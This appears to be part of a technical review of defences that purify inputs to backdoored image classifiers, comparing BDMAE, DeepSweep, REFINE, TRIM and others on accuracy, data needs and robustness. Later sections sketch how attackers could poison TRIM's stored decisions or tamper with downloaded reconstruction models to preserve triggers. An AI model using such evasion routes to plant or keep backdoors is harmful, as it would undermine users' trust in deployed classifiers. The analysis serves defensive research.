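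More classes also seem to hurt BDMAE more than they hurt a simple blur. The loss in clean accuracy rose from 4.7 points with 10 classes to 6.3 points with 100 for the strong blur that Sun and colleagues tested, and from 9.6 to 23.3 points for BDMAE's Base model. Unlike blur, BDMAE uses the predicted labels to decide what to replace, so it may replace more of the content that matters when labels change easily.

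### How much the image score contributes

Tests with only one of BDMAE's scores show how much each score contributes to the loss of clean accuracy. These tests used the Large model and 100 classes, on classifiers whose trigger was a three-pixel coloured square. Without a defence, clean accuracy was 82.6%.

| Scores used | Original thresholds | Thresholds raised where needed |
|---|---|---|
| Image score only | 54.7% | 68.9% |
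| Label score only | 72.1% | 73.4% |
| Both | 63.2% | 69.5% |

With the original thresholds, the image score causes most of the accuracy loss on clean images. Raising the thresholds when more than a quarter of the tokens qualify recovers 14 points of accuracy for the image score alone, but barely changes the result for the label score.

BDMAE can replace a patch of grass or fur that the masked autoencoder restored badly, even if hiding the patch never changed the label, because SSIM can be negative. Sun and colleagues observed minimum values between about −0.6 and −0.2, depending on the dataset, and they expect strongly negative values mainly on large photographs. The image score is one minus the SSIM, so a token with an SSIM of −0.2 gets an image score of 1.2. Even if its label score is zero, its final score is 0.6, which is enough to reach all five original thresholds.

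Refinement may not correct this because it leaves the average score of the candidate tokens unchanged, so a large area with high image scores can stay above the thresholds.

Even with the raised thresholds, however, the label score alone lowers accuracy by 9.2 points, and adding the image score lowers it by another 3.9. With 100 classes, the restored images probably often get the label of a similar class, which BDMAE counts as evidence of a trigger. Dropping the image score would recover less than a third of the lost accuracy and leave BDMAE weak against larger triggers.

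### Why triggered images can do better than clean ones

With the Base model and 50 classes, BDMAE's accuracy was 70.1% on backdoored images and 61.7% on clean ones. With 100 classes, the figures were 67.9% and 59.0%. The same pattern appeared on faces and with 10 classes, but the gap was only about one percentage point. Sun and colleagues do not explain why accuracy was lower on clean images.

As with Februus, the likely reason is that when an image contains a trigger, the defence targets the trigger rather than the content. On a clean image, the tokens whose removal changes the label are often the ones most important for classifying it correctly.

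The tests on clean classifiers, which don't respond to the patches, support this explanation. Adding the same kinds of patches to the images gave these classifiers no such advantage. With the Base model and 50 classes, accuracy was 61.8% without a patch and 61.4% with one. With 100 classes, it was 59.3% without a patch and 59.6% with one.

The gap also remains when BDMAE uses only the label score. In the tests with the three-pixel square and 100 classes, the Large model then had a clean accuracy of 73.4% and a backdoored accuracy of 77.6%.

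### Adapting the classifier with DeepSweep

If accuracy falls because the classifier has never seen altered images, training it on altered images should help. Sun and colleagues tried a range of simple image transformations on CIFAR-10 and found that weak ones left the attack working, while strong ones lowered clean accuracy too much. They concluded that the classifier would have to adapt to the altered images, but in their black-box setting the defender cannot retrain it.

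Qiu and colleagues do retrain it. Although their method, DeepSweep, has no learned reconstructor, it shows how much adaptation can help. It fine-tunes the classifier on clean images altered by one set of transformations, called a policy, and then applies a second policy to every incoming image. To find the two policies, Qiu and colleagues searched a library of 71 functions, including distortions, compression, noise and blurring:

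1. They applied each function to 200 clean and 200 triggered images for each of three known attacks, and kept those that left clean accuracy above 70% in all three cases.
2. They ranked these functions by average attack success and chose the best six. Three are median filters, which smooth the image by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. The others bend the image, shrink and pad it, or randomly shift, rotate and rescale it.
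3. They altered 10,000 clean images with all six functions and fine-tuned each backdoored classifier on them for five epochs.
4. They tried every combination of the six on triggered images and chose the one with the lowest attack success on the fine-tuned classifiers. It consists of two median filters followed by the random shift, rotation and rescaling.

None of the functions was enough alone. Without fine-tuning, the best one still left an average attack success of 58.3%.

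The three attacks in the search used a faint perturbation, a small group of altered pixels, and a watermark across celebrity photographs. Each cell lists clean accuracy followed by attack success.

| Defence | Faint perturbation, CIFAR-10 | Altered pixels, CIFAR-10 | Watermark, celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% / 98.5% | 89.5% / 99.0% | 96.0% / 100% |
| Six functions on inputs, no fine-tuning | 61.0% / 42.0% | 64.5% / 13.5% | 40.0% / 36.0% |
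| Fine-tuning only | 78.5% / 39.0% | 80.0% / 11.0% | 90.0% / 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning, six functions on inputs | 79.0% / 20.5% | 80.5% / 8.0% | 84.0% / 1.0% |
| Fine-tuning, three chosen functions on inputs | 81.0% / 18.0% | 82.5% / 8.0% | 91.0% / 1.0% |

The second and fourth rows use the same input transformation with different classifiers, and clean accuracy on faces rises from 40.0% to 84.0%. The transformed faces must therefore still contain enough information to identify most people, which is direct evidence that much of the loss comes from the classifier's unfamiliarity with the altered images.

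Fine-tuning also lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, by 9.5 and 11.5 points. Applying the three chosen functions then raised accuracy by 2.5 points in both cases, probably because fine-tuning had adapted the classifier to altered images.

Fine-tuning alone does not reliably remove the backdoor. On the face dataset, it stopped the watermark trigger, but a square trigger still succeeded 100% of the time. Combining fine-tuning with the chosen functions, applied to the inputs, lowered the square trigger's success rate to 1.5%.

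Qiu and colleagues then tested the policies on five attacks not used in the search. Across all eight attacks, average clean accuracy fell from 90.7% to 83.1% and average attack success fell from 95.4% to 5.3%. Shrink-and-pad had a similar clean accuracy, 83.7%, but left attack success at 50.2%.

Each of these accuracies comes from 200 images, so a measured 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points. DeepSweep's clean accuracy for the all-to-all attack on CIFAR-10 is 67.0% in one of the paper's tables and 76.5% in another, and the overall average uses the higher figure.

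DeepSweep requires much more from the defender than BDMAE does. The defender needs the classifier's weights and 10,000 clean images, presumably with labels. Searching for new policies also requires examples of triggered images, although a defender can reuse the published ones.

A defender with access to the classifier's weights could also fine-tune it on the output of a masked autoencoder or another reconstructor. The classification term in Do and colleagues' filters instead adapts the reconstructor to the classifier.

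### REFINE's argument about the trade-off

Chen, Shao and colleagues argue that adjusting the strength of a transformation cannot solve the problem. In their tests against a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, increasing the padding in shrink-and-pad or the masking ratio in BDMAE lowered both attack success and clean accuracy. They attribute this to the fixed meaning of the output labels, since an altered image of a frog must still look enough like a frog for the classifier to label it "frog".

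They support this argument with a theorem about a classifier F with K classes and a transformation that turns an image x into x̃:

E‖F(x) − F(x̃)‖ ≤ 2α√K · W₁(μ, μ̃)

The left side is the average distance between the classifier's output probabilities for x and x̃. On the right, μ and μ̃ are the distributions of the classifier's internal features for x and x̃. W₁ is the Wasserstein-1 distance, which measures how far features would have to move on average to turn one distribution into the other. The factor α is at least 1 and depends on how closely x̃ is tied to x.

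If x is a triggered image, the defender wants the output to change, but the theorem implies that it cannot change much unless the features do. Chen, Shao and colleagues conclude that defences which try to preserve the features to protect accuracy therefore limit their own effect on triggers.

The theorem does not prove that this conflict is unavoidable. It applies separately to clean and triggered images, so it allows a transformation to move the features of triggered images far while leaving those of clean images unchanged. BDMAE comes close to this with small patches on CIFAR-10.

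The bound is also loose. Two sets of probabilities can differ by at most √2 (about 1.41), so with ten classes the theorem adds no constraint unless W₁ is below about 0.22. The argument is more convincing for whole-image methods, which alter clean and triggered images in much the same way.

### Redrawing the image for a different label

REFINE assigns each class a substitute label and trains a U-Net to redraw images so that the classifier predicts that label. A fixed table then converts the predictions back to the original labels. The redrawn image therefore doesn't have to resemble its original class. The training images need no labels because the target for each is the label that the original classifier gives it, even if that label is wrong. A second loss term, the supervised contrastive loss, makes redrawn images with the same label more similar and those with different labels less similar.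 Without this term, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was up to 2.3 points lower.

On CIFAR-10, REFINE lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 to 3.0 percentage points across seven attacks. The table gives clean accuracy on 50 ImageNet classes. Adaptive-Patch is another patch attack.

| Attack | No defence | BDMAE | ZIP | REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 65.4% | 53.6% | 59.1% | 66.3% |
| Blended | 66.2% | 54.8% | 59.3% | 66.6% |
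| WaNet | 67.1% | 52.1% | 57.9% | 66.2% |
| PhysicalBA | 71.6% | 58.4% | 64.0% | 67.1% |
| BATT (rotation) | 67.8% | 58.9% | 65.9% | 66.2% |
| Label-consistent | 67.4% | 54.8% | 60.2% | 66.4% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 66.8% | 56.2% | 61.3% | 67.0% |

With REFINE, accuracy on ImageNet rose for three attacks and fell for four, by 0.9 points on average, a far smaller loss than with BDMAE or ZIP. Chen, Shao and colleagues nevertheless write that REFINE improves accuracy on ImageNet, and they attribute this to the extra depth that the U-Net adds to the model.

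Part of REFINE's advantage comes from training. Its U-Net learns from images like the classifier's training images and learns what that classifier responds to, whereas BDMAE uses a general model that has never been adjusted to the classifier. REFINE's small loss of accuracy is therefore also evidence that adapting the reconstructor and the classifier to each other helps, regardless of what the labels mean.

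ZIP, which uses a pretrained diffusion model, lowered clean accuracy by 9.3 to 15.5 points on CIFAR-10 but by only 1.8 to 9.2 points on the photographs, the opposite of BDMAE's pattern. Sun and colleagues note that when a diffusion model is used on images unlike its training data, such as images of a different resolution, its output may look right overall but have the wrong details. A poor match between the reconstruction model and the images can therefore lower accuracy more than a larger number of classes does.

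### Disabling a trigger without recovering the label

REFINE also shows that a low attack success rate can be misleading. Suppose the attacker's target is "ship" and REFINE's table maps "ship" to "frog". If a trigger survives the redrawing and still makes the classifier predict "ship", the system returns "frog". An attack success rate that counts only "ship" outputs would be zero, even though the trigger still determines the output.

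Attacks on REFINE succeeded at most 2.7% of the time in the main tests, but the results for these tests don't include backdoored accuracy. It is therefore unclear how often the U-Net disabled the trigger and how often the table only replaced one wrong label with another. This is also unclear in the test against an attacker who knew about REFINE. An attacker who wants one particular label would still fail, but one who only wants the classifier to be wrong might succeed.

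The effect is even clearer in encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers, called a representation, that other models use for tasks such as classification. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested several defences on encoders with seven backdoors, using the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

The existing defence DeDe lowered clean accuracy from about 76% to 29.6%. It also cut average attack success from 99.2% to 33.8%, but only 0.36% of triggered images got their true label. Against Noisy-Alignment, one of the seven attacks, DeDe cut attack success to 0.6%, but only 0.2% of triggered images got their true label, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

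These backdoors make the encoder represent any triggered image like an image of the target class, so the representation may contain very little about what the picture shows. Moving the representation away from the target class stops the attack but does not restore the missing content.

Chen, Dong and colleagues recover the content by also passing the image through two trusted encoders and adjusting the suspect representation until it is consistent with the trusted ones. On average, 66.5% of triggered images were then classified correctly, the attack success rate was 3.4%, and clean accuracy was 77.5%, slightly higher than without the defence.

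Much of this accuracy probably comes from the trusted encoders. In a separate test with four trusted encoders, accuracy was 62.5% on both clean and triggered images when all four worked normally. When all four received triggered images, accuracy on both fell to zero and attack success rose to 100%.

A purifier that works on the image itself usually has more to work with, because a small patch leaves most of the pixels untouched.

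## What clean data each method needs

A defender who trains a reconstructor needs clean images of the kind the classifier handles. BDMAE and TRIM need none, because they use public models already trained on large image collections.

| Method | Clean images | Labels? | From the classifier's own domain? | What else the images train or tune | Access to the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder (2017) | 60,000 (MNIST) | no | yes | nothing | outputs only |
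| VIF | 7,000 to 13,904 | yes | yes | nothing | weights |
| AIF | 7,000 to 13,904 | yes | yes | the trigger generator | weights |
| Februus | a training set for the GAN and a held-out set | only for the held-out set | yes | the heat-map threshold | weights |
| Paired translators | one for each training pair | no | yes, in practice | nothing | outputs only |
| DeepSweep | 10,000, plus 200 for each attack in the search | yes | yes, for the 10,000 | the classifier and the choice of transformations | weights |
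| REFINE | a set resembling the classifier's training images | no | yes | nothing | weights, in practice |
| BDMAE | none | no | – | nothing | predicted label |
| TRIM | none | no | – | nothing | predicted label |

Paired translators and DeepSweep's search also need triggered images.

Liu and colleagues assume that the defender has the classifier's original data or knows the distribution it came from. They trained the autoencoder and the classifier on the same 60,000 handwritten digits, the most favourable case. The company in their example would rarely have the vendor's training set, but it could collect unlabelled images from its own operations.

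DeepSweep needs a larger share of the dataset than its row suggests, because the celebrity dataset that Qiu and colleagues used has only 11,070 training images and 2,768 test images. A defender with that much clean, labelled data could train a new classifier without the backdoor, though fine-tuning for five epochs would take less compute.

The search for transformations depended less on the domain. It used only CIFAR-10 and celebrity photographs, but the chosen transformations, followed by fine-tuning, also worked on traffic signs. Attack success on the signs fell from 98.5% to 3.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 96.0% to 90.5%.

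### Training a filter on fewer images

Do and colleagues tested VIF and AIF on CIFAR-10 against the input-aware attack, reducing the training set from 7,000 images to as few as 350. Each cell gives the loss of clean accuracy in percentage points, then the attack success rate.

| Training images | VIF, 600 epochs | VIF, equal updates | AIF, 600 epochs | AIF, equal updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 7.7 / 3.1% | 7.7 / 3.1% | 5.3 / 5.3% | 5.3 / 5.3% |
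| 1,400 | 12.1 / 3.3% | 9.0 / 3.7% | 11.7 / 3.2% | 6.2 / 4.6% |
| 700 | 17.1 / 2.7% | 9.4 / 3.4% | 16.7 / 2.9% | 5.8 / 8.5% |
| 350 | 27.8 / 5.7% | 11.3 / 4.7% | 26.1 / 4.0% | 7.8 / 13.0% |

With a fixed 600 epochs, a smaller set also means fewer updates to the filter's weights. The "equal updates" columns correct for this with more epochs, about 12,000 for the smallest set. This recovers most of the lost accuracy, so the main problem in the other columns was too little training.

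With the same number of updates, shrinking the clean set from the largest size to the smallest raised VIF's recovery loss from 12.4 to 17.9 points but barely changed attack success against it. Attack success against AIF more than doubled, but it rose unevenly, so part of the increase may be due to chance. The smallest set has only about 35 images per class, which one person could label in an afternoon.

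This result is encouraging, but it covers one attack on one dataset. All the images came from the CIFAR-10 test set, so the experiment varied the amount of clean data but not its source. A defender who photographs the same kinds of objects with a different camera may get worse results.

Do and colleagues also ran Februus without a trained GAN, because the released code had no script for training one. They filled the holes with a standard OpenCV function, which needs no training data. On CIFAR-10 with BadNet+ patches, the setting that recovered the most true labels left attack success at 12.6% and lowered clean accuracy by almost 50 percentage points. It is unclear how much a GAN would have improved these results, since the heat maps were also unreliable on this classifier.

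### What "no extra data" means for BDMAE

Sun and colleagues write that BDMAE needs no additional training images for a particular defence task. However, its masked autoencoder was trained on ImageNet, and three of the six datasets used to test BDMAE are subsets of ImageNet. Each class in these subsets has about 1,300 training images and 50 test images, which matches ImageNet's standard split. The autoencoder's training data therefore probably included the images used to train the classifiers, but not the test images.

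BDMAE did better outside ImageNet, so this overlap does not explain its good results. The Large model lowered clean accuracy by 0.1 points on traffic signs, 0.6 on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 on faces, compared with 5.6 on ImageNet10. But the datasets also differ in image size and number of classes, so these figures do not measure the effect of pretraining. A direct test would compare masked autoencoders trained on different image collections and tested on the same images.

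The three other datasets are also fairly similar to ImageNet. CIFAR-10 shows animals and vehicles, as ImageNet does, and the traffic signs and faces are ordinary colour photographs. The tests show that BDMAE can handle new tasks and much smaller images, but they give little evidence of how it handles very different kinds of images.

Choosing BDMAE's settings is another hidden use of data. Sun and colleagues kept the settings fixed across all experiments, but they had compared several values on some of the same datasets, with triggered images. For example, they tried different values for the bonus that makes masks grow as connected regions on four defence tasks, and found that 0.5 did relatively well on all of them. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy likewise used test results to choose the size above which TRIM ignores a region. A defender can reuse these settings without images, but needs labelled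 images to check whether they suit a new domain.

### Medical, satellite and other unusual images

Sun and colleagues did not test BDMAE on medical or satellite images, so the problems below are inferred from how the method works.

A masked autoencoder trained on photographs will probably predict the texture of an X-ray or a microscope slide poorly. Poor predictions raise the image score where there is no trigger, and may also raise the label score by changing the predicted label. BDMAE could then replace up to a quarter of a clean image with content unlike the images the classifier was trained on.

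BDMAE also loses fine detail when it restores high-resolution images. In an X-ray 2,240 pixels wide, each token covers 160 by 160 pixels, but the masked autoencoder predicts only 16 by 16 pixels for that area, which BDMAE then enlarges tenfold. Satellite images often have infrared or other bands besides the three colours the public model accepts. BDMAE would have to be modified to restore those bands, and an attacker could place a trigger in one of them.

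Better pretraining would not stop BDMAE from mistaking small, real features for triggers. Suppose a classifier labels chest X-rays "tumour" or "healthy", and an X-ray shows one small tumour. The surrounding tissue gives little hint of the tumour, so the restoration leaves it out and the image score is high. Hiding the tumour changes the label to "healthy", so the label score is high too. BDMAE therefore cannot distinguish the tumour from a trigger, and may replace it with healthy tissue. A small ship on open water poses the same problem in a satellite image.

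A masked autoencoder trained on X-rays would avoid the poor textures, but it would still predict healthy tissue, because most X-rays show no tumour at any given spot. It would also need a large set of X-rays, which removes BDMAE's main advantage. TRIM can also erase small tumours, because it protects only large regions from removal. VIF and AIF are less likely to erase tumours, because their classification term penalises a filter that does so in correctly labelled training images.

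### Triggers in the supposedly clean set

Images that a defender assumes are clean may contain the trigger. They may come from a dataset that the attacker poisoned to plant the backdoor, or from a running system that has received real attacks. Do and colleagues describe attackers who post manipulated images online for others to collect and train on. A defender could collect these images too.

Contamination of this kind had little effect in the *DEFUSE* experiments, but that defence only detects triggers and does not purify images.

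The linear variational autoencoder described earlier gives an idea of how much contamination matters for purification. Suppose one pixel is black in every clean image and the trigger turns it white, a change of 255. If a share q of the training images carries the trigger, the pixel's variance is

s² = q(1 − q) × 255²

With D = 100, the trigger then changes the output by (1 − 100/s²) × 255, or by nothing if s² is below 100.

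| Share of training images with the trigger | Variance s² | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 65 | 0 |
| 1% | 644 | 215 |
| 10% | 5,852 | 251 |

At a poisoning rate of 10%, which many of the tests above used, the filter keeps almost the whole trigger. Below about 0.15%, it removes the trigger completely. An attack can succeed at far lower rates. In one case, about 50 poisoned images in 600,000 planted a backdoor in a face recognition system. The classifier must learn the trigger to fit the attacker's labels, but encoding such a rare pixel barely reduces the autoencoder's squared error. Real filters are nonlinear and may learn rarer patterns than this calculation suggests.

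For VIF and AIF, the effect of contaminated images also depends on their labels. If a frog image with the trigger carries the attacker's label, "ship", the classification term trains the filter to preserve the trigger, but if someone has relabelled the image "frog", the same term trains the filter to remove it. REFINE takes its training labels from the suspect classifier, which labels the triggered image "ship", so contamination would train its U-Net to preserve that prediction.

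A model that fills in hidden regions should tolerate contaminated training data better, as long as the mask covers the whole trigger. If 1% of the training images have the white pixel, the prediction that minimizes squared error for that hidden pixel is a brightness of about 3 out of 255, which is almost black. A partly visible trigger is more dangerous, because the model may have learned to complete it.

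TRIM does not train on incoming images, but it stores its decisions about them. Suppose the target label is "ship" and an attacker submits an image of a real ship with the trigger on it. Inpainting the trigger leaves the label unchanged, so TRIM stores the trigger as harmless. TRIM blanks out everything around a region before computing its feature vector, so the same trigger on a frog should give a very similar vector. TRIM could then reuse the earlier decision and leave the trigger in place. One image might be enough for this attack, but this is a prediction from the published procedure and still needs testing.

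### Trusting downloaded weights

BDMAE protects against a classifier from an untrusted source by adding a second downloaded model. TRIM adds three: Segment Anything, the network that computes feature vectors, and Stable Diffusion for large photographs. Both defences assume that the attacker has not tampered with the added models.

*The Platonic Defense*, by Chen and colleagues, considers attackers who release a pretrained encoder that works normally until an image carries a trigger. The attacker can plant the backdoor through unlabelled training data or by changing the weights. Chen and colleagues' defence relies on public encoders that they assume are clean. They did not study image reconstructors, but a masked autoencoder also contains a pretrained encoder, so it may be vulnerable to the same kinds of attack.

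A compromised masked autoencoder could leave clean images unaltered but redraw the classifier's trigger wherever the mask hides it if a small cue appears elsewhere in the picture. The restorations would then match the original image and get the same label, so both of BDMAE's scores would stay low and BDMAE would leave the trigger in place. TRIM never inpaints large background regions, so a compromised segmentation model could preserve a trigger by merging it with one.

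Both attacks require the attacker to know the classifier's trigger and control a second model, which is much harder if the models come from unrelated publishers. Downloading the weights from the original publisher and verifying the file's checksum protects against later tampering, but not against poisoning of the training data before the model's release.
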